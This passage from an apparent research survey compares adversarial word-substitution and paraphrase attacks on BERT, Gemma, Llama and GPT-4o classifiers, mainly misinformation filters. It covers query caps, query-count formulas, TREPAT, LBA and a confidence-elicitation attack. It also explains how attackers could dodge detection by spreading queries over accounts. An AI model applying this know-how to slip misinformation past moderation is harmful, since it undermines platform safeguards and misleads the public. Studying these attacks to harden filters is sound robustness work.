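Gemma 7B differs from BERT in more than being a decoder. It has about 60 times as many parameters as the standard BERT, it was trained on different text, and Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned it by a different method. Any of these differences could have changed the attack's success rate. The two Gemma models share an architecture, so being a decoder can't explain why one was more vulnerable than BERT on hyperpartisan news and the other less. PWWS flipped 64% of BERT's correct decisions there, 97% of Gemma 2B's and 40% of Gemma 7B's.

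The fine-tuning method is probably the least important of these concerns. Yang and colleagues trained three models with and without LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a few added ones, and the attack success rates differed by less than half a percentage point. Storing the weights at lower precision changed the rates by at most two points. The team ran both checks only on film reviews and only with its own attack, so an effect on Gemma trained with 600 examples is still possible.

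The form of the output had more influence, at least in small models. Yang and colleagues usually had OPT write its answer as a word, but they also tested a version with an output layer that gives one score per class, like BERT's. With that layer, the attack's success rate against the smallest OPT model rose from 23% to 32%. In models with 1.3 billion or more parameters, the difference was less than two percentage points. They suspect that such a layer makes the attack direction easier to find. If so, some of a small decoder's apparent robustness comes from how it gives its answer.

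Yang and colleagues conclude that decoders are more robust than encoder-decoders such as T5. At about 3 billion parameters, their attack succeeded on 64% of full-length film reviews against T5 and 17% against OPT. On news topics, however, the figures are 21% and 23%, and on classifying encyclopaedia entries they are 13% and 24%. The conclusion holds on the three tasks with two classes but not on the two with more. T5 also can't stand in for BERT, and neither can Flan-T5, which *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares with BERT using TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

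Turbal and colleagues' smaller models provide the nearest thing to a fair comparison. BERT and the smallest GPT-2 are almost the same size, and neither used LoRA. Although they were trained on different text, TextFooler's success rates against them are within two percentage points of each other on all three datasets. Its success rates against BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two encoders of similar size, differ by 19 points on political bias.

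## How many queries the attacks need, and what a cap does to them

Most of the experiments so far let the attacker query the target model as often as the attack required, which someone trying to get past a company's filter could rarely do. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, reran BERT-Attack on the four BODEGA tasks with at most 50 queries per text. The length of the text mattered far more than the kind of classifier. On BERT and the two Gemma models, the attack changed 35% to 41% of the decisions on single sentences and none on full news articles.

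### The cost of a greedy attack

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are greedy attacks, meaning that they settle on one substitution at a time and never revisit it. The attacker spends one query on the original text, one per word on the ranking and one on each candidate replacement. If a text has n words and the attacker works through v of them, trying c₁ candidates for the first, c₂ for the second and so on, the total is

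Q = 1 + n + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_v)

The length of the text determines the first two terms. The sum in brackets also depends on the target model, because some models change their prediction sooner than others.

For a 20-word film review, the attacker needs 21 queries to rank the words. If 30 of TextFooler's 50 synonyms for each word pass its filters and the class flips at the third word, the attack takes 21 + 3 × 30 = 111 queries. A cap of 50 would leave 29 queries after the ranking, one too few to test every candidate for the first word.

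News articles take many more queries to attack. Przybyła and colleagues report that those in BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task average 709 words, so the attack uses 710 queries on an article of that length before it tries any replacement. A cap of 50 queries stops it after it has scored 49 words, or 7% of the article. In general, a cap of B queries leaves none for a replacement if the text has more than B − 2 words, so a cap of 50 rules out success on any text longer than 48 words, however fragile the classifier is.

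Average query counts for TextFooler, which Guo and colleagues give for four datasets, allow a check on this arithmetic.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Original text plus ranking | Average queries | Left for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 21 | 110 | 89 |
| AG's News | 43 | 44 | 255 | 211 |
| Yelp | 152 | 153 | 406 | 253 |
| IMDB | 215 | 216 | 733 | 517 |

Every average is well above the number of queries needed for the ranking alone, as expected. When attacking BERT with the largest budget that Guo and colleagues allowed, TextFooler changed about three words of a short review and about 12 of a long one. Dividing the last column by these counts gives between 20 and 45 candidates per changed word, which is plausible for a list of 50 shortened by two filters. The check is rough because the paper doesn't name the target model behind the averages.

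The averages are also lower than those of Jin and colleagues, who counted 166 queries on MR and 827 on Yelp. Differences in the target or filter settings could explain this, but a published query count may be off by about a factor of two.

Longer texts take more queries to attack, but the number of queries grows more slowly than the length. An IMDB review is almost 11 times as long as an MR sentence but takes under seven times as many queries, because the number of words the attacker has to replace also grows more slowly than the length.

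The formula overestimates the number of queries for very long texts. On BERT, TextFooler averaged 661 queries per news article in BODEGA, fewer than the 710 that the ranking alone should take. This is probably because BODEGA's classifiers process only about the first 512 tokens, so the attack software may never rank the words after that point.

The counts for DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, support this explanation. It averaged between 386 and 396 queries per article on all four targets, although its success rate ranged from 18% to 53%. The count hardly changed with success, which suggests that nearly all the queries were used for ranking. Ranking the words in a BODEGA article therefore probably takes about 390 queries, which is still almost eight times the cap of 50.

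### Query counts on BERT and Gemma

Ranking the words takes the same number of queries on any target, so an attack needs more queries on a decoder only if it has to try more substitutions before the predicted class changes. In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues averaged the number of queries over all the texts attacked, including those on which the attack failed. A failed attack usually goes through the whole word list, so a low success rate raises the average.

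The table covers BERT-Attack in the targeted setting, with no cap on queries. Each cell gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 754 (95%) | 762 (95%) | 2,313 (55%) |
| Propaganda | 100 (79%) | 94 (85%) | 110 (78%) |
| Fact-checking | 207 (62%) | 254 (76%) | 174 (80%) |
| Rumours | 366 (69%) | 259 (93%) | 202 (100%) |

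BERT-Attack generally used fewer queries on models where it succeeded more often. On news articles, it succeeded equally often on BERT and Gemma 2B and used almost the same number of queries on each. It used three times as many on Gemma 7B because it kept failing. On rumours, it succeeded more often on the Gemma models than on BERT and used fewer queries. The only clear exception is Gemma 2B on fact-checking, where the attack did better than on BERT but used more queries.

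TextFooler fits the same pattern in the untargeted setting. In all four tasks, it used more queries on Gemma 7B than on BERT and succeeded less often. On news articles, it used 72% more queries and its success rate fell from 92% to 51%. On the other tasks, it used between 3% and 21% more queries.

PWWS used nearly the same number of queries on all three models, within about 3% in each task, so the number seems to depend almost entirely on the text. Genetic used fewer queries on both Gemma models than on BERT in every task. On rumours it averaged 4,425 queries on BERT and 1,197 on Gemma 7B. Its success rate there was slightly lower on Gemma 7B (40% against 46%), so the drop in queries wasn't because Gemma was easier to fool. Perhaps the search stops early when none of its altered texts changes the probability, but that is a guess.

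The same attack doesn't generally need more queries against a fine-tuned decoder than against BERT. It needs more when the decoder resists it better, and the main example is Gemma 7B on hyperpartisan news.

Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, counted queries on single-sentence film reviews. Despite the title, the targets were BERT, three of its relatives and XLNet, a model of similar age that predicts words one at a time, as decoders do. BERT-Attack averaged 135 queries on BERT and 85 on XLNet. It also had to change fewer words on XLNet (2.4, against 3.1 on BERT). These figures agree well with the formula, which would give 21 queries for the ranking and roughly 26 to 37 candidates per changed word.

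The comparison between the models is weaker. All the misclassification rates in the paper are multiples of 10%, which suggests very small samples, perhaps as few as ten texts per attack.

Vitorino and colleagues also tested an attack that replaces words from a fixed checklist without ranking them first. It averaged just over two queries per text, but caused only 10% to 40% of the reviews to be misclassified. An attack that makes typing errors needed 339 to 381 queries, more than BERT-Attack, although it changed fewer words. Finding small edits can still take many queries when each word can be changed in many ways.

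### What a cap does to existing attacks

The query budget TextFooler needs is different from its average of 110 queries. Guo and colleagues showed this on BERT by testing budgets around the average on each dataset.

| Dataset | Budgets tested (queries per text) | TextFooler's success rate at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 / 100 / 150 | 14% / 52% / 73% |
| AG's News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16% / 36% / 56% |
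| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32% / 63% / 80% |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40% / 66% / 75% |

TextFooler failed on between a third and two thirds of the texts at the middle budget in each row, even though that budget is close to the average query count. Some texts need far more queries than the average. Even with the largest budgets, TextFooler's success rate stayed well below the 85% to 93% that Jin and colleagues reported on these datasets without a cap.

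A query cap lowers an attack's success rate less when the target is easier to fool. On IMDB with 400 queries, TextFooler succeeded 77% of the time against a convolutional network, compared with 40% against BERT. The predicted class of an easier target changes after fewer substitutions, so more attacks finish within the cap.

At the smallest budget on MR, TextFooler reached 14% and the label-only attacks reached 91%, even though they get less information from the target. Their random jump doesn't use queries to rank the words, so every query has a chance of flipping the label. Extra information about the target therefore helps only if the attacker has enough queries to use it. The label-only attacks produce worse text, however, as the older ones changed roughly two to three times as many words as TextFooler did when it succeeded.

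For decoders, the best evidence comes from comparing BERT-Attack's uncapped results in BODEGA with later results capped at 50 queries. Both experiments used the same tasks and classifier designs. The table gives the share of decisions that the attack changed, first without the cap and then with it.

| Task | Average length (words) | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 70% → 35% | 72% → 41% | 67% → 36% |
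| Fact-checking | 41 | 77% → 31% | 83% → 32% | 85% → 33% |
| Rumours | 320 | 44% → 5% | 73% → 7% | 52% → 7% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 96% → 0% | 91% → 0% | 75% → 0% |

With a cap of 50 queries, BERT-Attack kept roughly half of its success on propaganda, 40% on fact-checking and 10% to 14% on rumours across all three models. These proportions fall as the texts get longer and barely depend on the model attacked. The few successes on rumours presumably came from short threads, since ranking the words in a thread of average length would use up the budget. On hyperpartisan news, the attack used all 50 queries on every article and never changed a decision. This does not show that the classifiers are robust, because the same attack fooled them on 75% to 96% of the articles when it was allowed more queries.

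One remedy is to skip the ranking and try replacements from the start. Przybyła and colleagues tested this with a version of BERT-Attack that visits the words in random order. On hyperpartisan news at 50 queries, it changed 11% of BERT's decisions, 28% of Gemma 2B's and 20% of Gemma 7B's. On propaganda sentences it did about as well as the original. But on fact-checking, its success rate against BERT was 17%, compared with 31% for the original.

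In fact-checking, finding the right word to replace may be worthwhile even though ranking 41 words uses most of a 50-query budget, because a claim often depends on one name or number. Propaganda may contain several words whose replacement would change the classifier's decision, in which case choosing at random works about as well.

### TREPAT

Przybyła and colleagues designed their attack, TREPAT, to work within a tight cap of 50 queries. Social media platforms don't publish how many posts they accept from one user, so the researchers based the cap on outside estimates of 10 to 100 a day. These estimates come from the help pages of companies that sell tools for managing social media accounts. They describe limits on posting, so they are only an indirect guide to how many versions of a text someone could submit before a moderation system reacted.

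TREPAT can replace whole phrases as well as single words. The attacker first splits the text into lines and sentences, then into shorter phrases where the pieces would still have at least 60 characters. In preliminary tests, language models often left out important parts of long sentences and lost the meaning of very short fragments.

The attacker then prompts a language model on their own machine for five rephrasings of each fragment, with as few changes as possible. Przybyła and colleagues tried six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. None was consistently best, so they chose OLMo 7B because its developers are unusually open about how they made it. Asking for a change of style worked best. They requested informal versions of news sentences, articles and encyclopaedic claims, and formal versions of Twitter threads.

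The rephrased fragments usually contain more changes than the attack needs, so the attacker takes them apart. In the paper's example, the input is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." Gemma 2B rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." An algorithm that aligns the two sentences finds three separate changes:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
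- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

TREPAT discards changes that only add or delete words, because these often come from moving content around and make no sense on their own. It also discards any change that affects more than two thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text.

The attacker now looks for a combination of changes that flips the decision. Twenty changes that don't overlap allow more than a million combinations, so TREPAT uses beam search, which follows only the most promising options. The attacker submits versions of the text with a single change each and notes how far each one lowers the probability of the original class. The five that lower it most go on to the next round, where the attacker adds another change to each. The search ends when the decision flips or the queries run out. If the changes run out first, the language model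 rephrases the best version so far and the process starts again.

This design removes the n from the formula for the number of queries, so starting an attack on a long article takes no more queries than starting one on a short sentence. Running the language model takes computing time but no queries to the target. After the query on the original text, every query tests a version that might succeed.

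### TREPAT's results on BERT and Gemma

Przybyła and colleagues tested the full method and a simple version that submits the language model's rephrasings whole. They compared these with BERT-Attack, its random-order version, and BeamAttack, a word-substitution attack that also uses beam search. The table gives BODEGA scores at a cap of 50 queries.

| Task | Target | BERT-Attack | Random-order BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
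|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BERT | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Propaganda | Gemma 2B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | Gemma 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Fact-checking | BERT | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Fact-checking | Gemma 2B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Fact-checking | Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Rumours | BERT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
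| Rumours | Gemma 2B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Rumours | Gemma 7B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Hyperpartisan news | Gemma 2B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Hyperpartisan news | Gemma 7B | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

One of the two TREPAT versions has the highest score in 11 of the 12 rows, counting a tie with BERT-Attack on propaganda against BERT. TREPAT's advantage is largest on long texts, as expected from the query-count formula. TREPAT and BERT-Attack are about equal on propaganda sentences, which are short enough for BERT-Attack to finish its ranking and still try some replacements.

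TREPAT's lead is smaller against Gemma on two tasks. On fact-checking, simple TREPAT beats BERT-Attack by 0.15 when the target is BERT but by only 0.06 when the target is either Gemma model. On hyperpartisan news against Gemma 2B, the random-order version of BERT-Attack scores almost as high as TREPAT and changed 28% of decisions, compared with 22.5% for simple TREPAT. TREPAT still scores higher because its altered articles are more similar to the originals.

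Simple TREPAT often succeeds by changing too much of the text. It flipped 75% of Gemma 7B's decisions on propaganda, nearly twice as many as the full version, but its BODEGA score was lower. Its character similarity averaged only 0.36, so it had rewritten most of each sentence. This is less of a problem on news articles, because one rephrased sentence is a small part of a 709-word article. There, simple TREPAT flipped 30% of BERT's decisions with a character similarity of 0.98.

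Neither kind of classifier is consistently safer under the cap. The full version of TREPAT changed 44% of BERT's decisions on fact-checking, compared with 33% for Gemma 2B and 34% for Gemma 7B, but on rumours it changed 14% of BERT's and 18% of each Gemma model's. BERT-Attack did slightly better against Gemma than against BERT on the three tasks where it had any success, but the difference was mostly one or two percentage points on about 400 texts, which could easily be chance.

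Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with caps of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the scores over all tasks and targets. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the other attacks at caps from 10 to 100, but BeamAttack did better at 250. More queries let BeamAttack's broad search over single words find better replacements, while TREPAT can only combine what its language model has generated.

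The average doesn't show the effect of text length. BERT-Attack had already caught up with TREPAT on propaganda sentences at 50 queries, but 250 queries wouldn't be enough for it to finish ranking the words in a typical news article. The cap at which the older methods become competitive must therefore be much higher for articles than for sentences, and the figure of 250 is specific to this mix of tasks.

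The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because BeamAttack was designed for unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues ran it with the lowest settings its designers had considered, but they didn't redesign it for a small budget, and they expect that other attacks could improve with tuning. TREPAT was also at a disadvantage, because language models tend to replace crude or sensitive wording, which is common in misinformation, with euphemisms that often stray too far from the original to be useful.

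### Saving queries by learning from earlier attacks

BeamAttack comes from InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in which teams attacked classifiers for the BODEGA tasks. The competition produced stronger attacks, but according to Przybyła and colleagues, the best entries sometimes sent several thousand queries to alter a single text. These entries replaced words one after another with suggestions from a language model. Only one team had a large language model rephrase the text, and its results were poor.

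XARELLO, an earlier attack by the inventors of TREPAT, assumes that the attacker will target the same classifier many times. In an adaptation phase, the attacker sends the classifier many altered texts and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to learn which changes tend to work. After that, each new text takes far fewer queries.

The adaptation phase isn't free, though, and its cost has to be spread over the later attacks. If adaptation takes A queries, each later text takes q, and the attacker goes on to alter m texts, the average cost per text is

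A/m + q

Suppose, for illustration, that adaptation takes 20,000 queries and each later text takes 10. An attacker with 100 texts would need an average of 210 queries per text, while an attacker with 10,000 texts would need 12. The method therefore suits an organised campaign much better than a single user with a blocked post. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work if the operator updates the classifier frequently, because the attacker would have to learn the classifier's weaknesses again.

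*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) presents an attack on misinformation detectors. It rejects reinforcement learning because each round of learning requires a query to the detector, and commercial services limit the rate of queries and charge for them. It instead uses two language-model agents that repeatedly rewrite a claim. CAMOUFLAGE's objection holds if every practice query counts, but XARELLO's use of reinforcement learning makes sense if the attacker can practise on a stable classifier before a cap applies.

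### What limits an attacker in practice

Price matters mainly when the target is a paid commercial service. Such services often charge by the amount of text, and a longer text needs both more queries and longer ones. Ranking the words in a text of n words takes about n queries of about n words each, or roughly n² words. That is about 400 words for a 20-word review and about 500,000 for a 709-word article. With TREPAT and a cap of 50 queries, the attacker would send at most about 35,000 words for the same article. Posting on a social network is usually free, so against the network's own filter the number of attempts is a more serious obstacle than the price.

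A daily limit slows an attack down but doesn't necessarily stop it. At 10 to 100 posts a day, ranking the words of a 709-word article would take 8 to 71 days, and TextFooler's average of 110 queries on a short review would take 2 to 11 days. An attacker could wait that long or use several accounts, though by then a rumour about recent news might no longer be worth posting. Przybyła and colleagues also expect operators to update their classifiers often to keep up with current topics, which would make earlier queries less useful. They left BODEGA without a limit because, they say, limits differ greatly between services.

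The similarity of the queries may be a bigger problem for the attacker than their number. During the ranking, each query is the original text with one word missing or masked, so an operator who compares submissions would see hundreds of nearly identical texts. Guo and colleagues mention this risk of exposure as a reason to keep budgets small. Vitorino and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a defence in which the operator checks recent queries in real time, temporarily blocks runs of suspiciously similar ones and passes them to security staff.

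How well this would work depends on how many innocent users it would flag. People legitimately repost an article or correct a typo and try again, but few do so 50 times, so an attack from a single account should be fairly easy to detect. Attackers who spread their queries over many accounts would be harder to spot, because thousands of people also submit near-identical copies of popular articles. TREPAT's versions also resemble each other, but there are far fewer of them, which makes them harder for an operator to notice.

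TREPAT and the BODEGA attacks that rank words also need the classifier's probability for each version of the text, which a platform is unlikely to provide. A user whose post is blocked normally learns only that it was blocked. A cap of 50 queries is therefore realistic, but each query gives the attacker more information than a platform normally would. Przybyła and colleagues kept the need for probabilities in TREPAT partly on purpose, so that companies could use it to test their own filters but outsiders couldn't readily use it against them.

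## Attacks on prompted models that return only a label

When a chat model used as a classifier returns only a label, an attacker can't use TextFooler, BERT-Attack or TREPAT. Two studies give detailed figures for label-only word substitution on such models. Guo and colleagues made Llama 2 misclassify about 90% of short film reviews with at most 50 queries per text. Formento and colleagues managed about 20% on Llama 3 with their own attack, and 8% to 10% with two older ones.

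Much of the gap probably comes from Formento and colleagues' minimum similarity requirement, which the average altered film review in the other study would not meet.

### How LBA improves a text

LBA begins with the random jump described earlier. What Guo and colleagues changed is how the attacker then cleans up the misclassified text.

*TextHoaxer* (2022) was an early attempt to attack label-only models on a small query budget. The older genetic search maintains many versions of a text, so with few queries it can't improve any of them much. TextHoaxer works on a single version. It records how far each word has moved from the original in the embedding space, then estimates how to shrink those movements while keeping the label wrong.

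Guo and colleagues object that such methods are greedy, so they can miss a better combination of changes. Trying every combination is impractical, because eight changed positions with 51 options each (50 synonyms and the original word) give about 46 trillion combinations.

LBA samples from the combinations instead. The attacker picks one of the changed positions at random and puts in a random synonym, and may pick the same position again later. Before submitting the new text, the attacker calculates an acceptance rate from information already at hand and usually drops the candidate if the rate is low, so only accepted candidates use a query.

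The formula comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing examples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. If x* is the current text and x′ the candidate, the acceptance rate is

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] ÷ [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)])

Here π scores how promising a text is, and g is meant to correct for the search moving more easily in one direction than in the other. The score is a product,

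π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′)

A is based on how many times a change at each position has produced a misclassified text. The softmax function turns these counts into weights. The counts take the place of the word ranking that TextFooler gets from probabilities.

Q measures quality, with half of its weight on changing fewer words, a quarter on similarity to the original, and the rest on grammar and perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. As printed, the formula gives less fluent text a higher score on the perplexity term, probably because a minus sign is missing.

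In an invented example, the candidate changes a position with two recorded flips, and the last change to the current text was at a position with three. The ratio of the A terms is e^(2−3), or 0.37. Quality rises from 0.60 to 0.66, a ratio of 1.10. Similarity to the original rises from 0.80 to 0.84, so the g factor is e^(0.80−0.84), or 0.96. The acceptance rate is 0.37 × 1.10 × 0.96, or about 0.39. The attacker draws a random number between zero and a fixed upper limit and submits the candidate if its acceptance rate is higher than that number. With a limit of 1, the attacker would submit this candidate to the model about 39% of the time.

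The example also shows that differences in quality can hardly make up for a lead of three flips in the record, since each extra flip multiplies the score by 2.7 and three multiply it by about 20.

If the model misclassifies the submitted text, the attacker restores as many original words as possible and continues from there until the query budget runs out.

In theory, Metropolis-Hastings sampling settles into the right distribution after a long run, but 50 queries are too few for that. Better evidence for LBA comes from an experiment on BERT in which Guo and colleagues removed parts of the score. LBA left 16.6% of the words in short film reviews changed when the score used only quality, 19.6% when it used only the flip record, and 14.0% when it used both. The flip record also raised the share of accepted candidates that flipped the label from 22% to 29%.

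### LBA on Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues then ran LBA and three earlier label-only attacks on chat models, including Vicuna, which is derived from Llama 2. They used 500 texts from each of two datasets, with a budget of 50 queries for each short film review in MR and 200 for each longer customer review in Yelp. The table includes BERT under the same budgets for comparison.

| Dataset | Target | Success rate (all four attacks) | Words changed: TextHoaxer | Words changed: LeapAttack | Words changed: HQA-Attack | Words changed: LBA |
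|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BERT | 91% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR | Llama 2 7B | 90% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
| MR | Vicuna 7B | 97% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| MR | GPT-4o variant | 72% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| Yelp | BERT | 97% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | Llama 2 7B | 63% | 27.9% | 29.3% | 28.1% | 12.9% |
| Yelp | Vicuna 7B | 75% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 9.8% |
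| Yelp | GPT-4o variant | 51% | 33.1% | 34.6% | 31.4% | 22.3% |

Each row has one success rate because all four attacks use the same random jump. LBA changed the fewest words in every row, as the last column shows.

The identity of the third chat model is uncertain. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives its full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". In OpenAI's naming, "tts" stands for text-to-speech, and a text-to-speech model can't return a written label. The target was presumably another GPT-4o model, perhaps GPT-4o mini.

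The GPT-4o variant, whichever it was, resisted the attacks better than the other models. In a 20-word film review, LBA changed about three words to fool BERT and four to fool the GPT-4o variant, while the other attacks changed four or five words for BERT and six or seven for the GPT-4o variant. In a Yelp review of average length, LBA changed 12 words for BERT and 34 for the GPT-4o variant. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they exclude the texts on which attacks against the GPT-4o variant failed.

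Llama 2 was about as easy to fool as BERT on short reviews but much harder on long ones. Long reviews usually repeat their verdict several times, so a few random substitutions leave plenty of evidence for the right label, yet they still fooled BERT 97% of the time. Perhaps a fine-tuned encoder relies more on particular words that happened to be useful in its training data, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

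Maheshwary and colleagues, who invented the jump, stopped it after changing 30% of the words, but here three of the attacks on the GPT-4o variant left more than 30% changed on average, even after cleaning up. Some of these attacks would have counted as failures under the original limit.

In one published example, Llama 2 stopped classifying a restaurant review as positive after LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious". In the same review, TextHoaxer replaced "would" with "couldnt", so that the writer's pick from the menu "couldnt be the enchiladas", which reverses the recommendation.

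### Asking the model how sure it is

Formento and colleagues attacked chat models that don't return probabilities by asking the model how confident it was and using its answer in place of the missing probability. They call this confidence elicitation.

The attacker sends two prompts for each text. In the first, the attacker asks the model to list its best guesses at the label, with 20 guesses for film reviews and news items. In the second, the attacker repeats the guesses and asks the model to rate each one as Highest, High, Medium, Low or Lowest. The list can contain both labels even when the temperature is close to zero, because the model writes all the guesses in one answer.

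The attacker then turns the ratings into points. On the most natural reading of the paper, every class starts with one point. Each guess adds one point to its class, plus between five points for Highest and one for Lowest. If α_c is the total for class c, the estimated probability is that class's share of all the points,

μ_c = α_c ÷ (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_C)

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one.

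Suppose the model makes only four guesses about a review: positive (Highest), positive (High), positive (Medium) and negative (Low). Positive gets 1 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 16 points and negative gets 1 + 3 = 4, so the estimated probability of positive is 0.80. After a word is swapped, the guesses become positive (Medium), positive (Low), positive (Low) and negative (Highest). Positive now has 11 points and negative has 7, which lowers the estimate to 0.61. The label is still positive, but the attacker can tell from the lower estimate that the swap helped, which the label alone would not have revealed.

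With this signal, the attacker can work forwards from the original text, as TextFooler does, without a random jump. The attacker chooses up to five words at random and looks up synonyms in the same adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses. The attacker discards any version that falls below the similarity minimum, submits the others, and keeps a substitution if it lowers the estimated probability of the current class.

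One film review in the paper describes "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama 3 classified it as positive, with an estimated probability of 0.13 for negative. Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised that probability to 0.33, and then changing "look" to "heed" raised it to 0.78, which flipped the label.

The method assumes that the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct. Formento and colleagues checked this by comparing confidence with accuracy on 500 texts per task. The average gap for Llama 3 was 13 percentage points on film reviews, 14 on news topics and 5 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They concluded that the model is well calibrated.

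That check compares different texts, whereas the attack depends on confidence changing when a single text is edited slightly. A model's confidence can have one property without the other. On a second measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3's confidence scored 0.97 for separating the classes on film reviews but only 0.66 on StrategyQA, yet the attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA. Llama 3 answered only 60% of those questions correctly before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably close calls that almost any change could reverse.

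### Success rates of the confidence attack

The comparison below covers about 500 texts per dataset, and its last three columns give attack success rates. SST-2 consists of short film reviews from the same source as MR. SSPAttack, from 2023, changes many words until the label flips, then restores or improves them one at a time.

| Target | Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence attack |
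|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | AG's News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | AG's News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

The confidence attack ranks first in every row, though its lead over TextHoaxer with Mistral on film reviews is small enough to be due to chance. Formento and colleagues also tried asking the target model to rewrite each text with synonyms, up to 20 times, without feedback. This fooled the model on fewer than 4% of the texts in every test.

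These rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches, and the 20% in the table for Llama 3 on film reviews came from a fairly light search. Success rose to 28% when Formento and colleagues first ranked the words by deleting each one and measuring the change in the model's stated confidence. In a smaller test of about 100 reviews, allowing 50 synonyms per word instead of 10 raised success from 20% to 33%.

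The list of 20 guesses seems to matter less on easy tasks. A simpler version, which prompts for one guess and a confidence between 0 and 1, reached 17% on film reviews classified by Llama 3, close to the full method's 20%, and took less than a third of the time. But on StrategyQA it reached only 26%, compared with 46% for the full method.

Formento and colleagues also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With 20 synonyms per word, the confidence attack succeeded on 15% of film reviews, 9% of news items and 30% of StrategyQA questions. With 50 synonyms, word ranking and more words to change, it reached 28%, 15% and 37%. These changes raised the average number of queries per successful attack on news items from 82 to 412. SSPAttack reached 5%, 1% and 20%. The percentages suggest about 100 texts per dataset, so SSPAttack's 1% would be a single news item.

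They conclude that GPT-4o is more robust than the smaller models, and the results support this for film reviews and news. This may be partly because GPT-4o is better at the task. Before the attack, it classified 87% or 88% of the news items correctly, compared with 62% for Llama 3, so it probably had fewer borderline correct answers.

Randomness in the model's answers can inflate these figures. At a temperature of 0.7, the confidence attack's success rate rose from 20% to 36% against Llama 3 on film reviews, and from 38% to 78% against Mistral on news items. The attack stops at the first wrong label, so every query is another chance for the label to change by accident. SSPAttack's success rate against Llama 3 on film reviews fell from 10% to 5%. It has to keep a text misclassified through many further queries, and random changes in the label probably make that harder.

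### What one query costs

Formento and colleagues report that, when Llama 3 classified film reviews, the confidence attack averaged 26 queries per success, against 171 for TextHoaxer and 83 for SSPAttack. They define a query as one call to the model. But the confidence attack sends two prompts for each text, so the comparison depends on which of them were counted.

The reported query numbers almost certainly count classified texts rather than model calls. In the test where the model rewrote its own input, each of the 20 rounds took one call to write a new version and another to classify it. The reported average is 21, which fits one query per new version plus one for the original. A run of the confidence attack with only one synonym per word averaged 1.95 queries on StrategyQA, which would be impossible if the original text alone counted as two.

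The 26 queries therefore take about 51 model calls, each returning a list of 20 items. If one TextHoaxer query is a single call, the confidence attack still needs fewer calls per success on film reviews. On StrategyQA it would need about 22 calls, slightly more than SSPAttack's 20.

Averages over successful attacks also leave out the queries spent on failed ones, which count toward an attacker's query budget too. Dividing the average over all attacks by the success rate gives the number of queries spent per successful attack. These are the figures for Llama 3.

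| Dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence attack | Confidence attack, in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 296 | 114 | 111 | 221 |
| AG's News | 125 | 163 | 139 | 279 |
| StrategyQA | 78 | 27 | 19 | 37 |

On this measure, the confidence attack and SSPAttack are about level on film reviews, though SSPAttack may need fewer model calls. The confidence attack's advantage there is that it succeeds on twice as many texts. Someone who needs to get one particular post past a filter would care more about the success rate than about the average number of queries.

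### How much the similarity minimum explains

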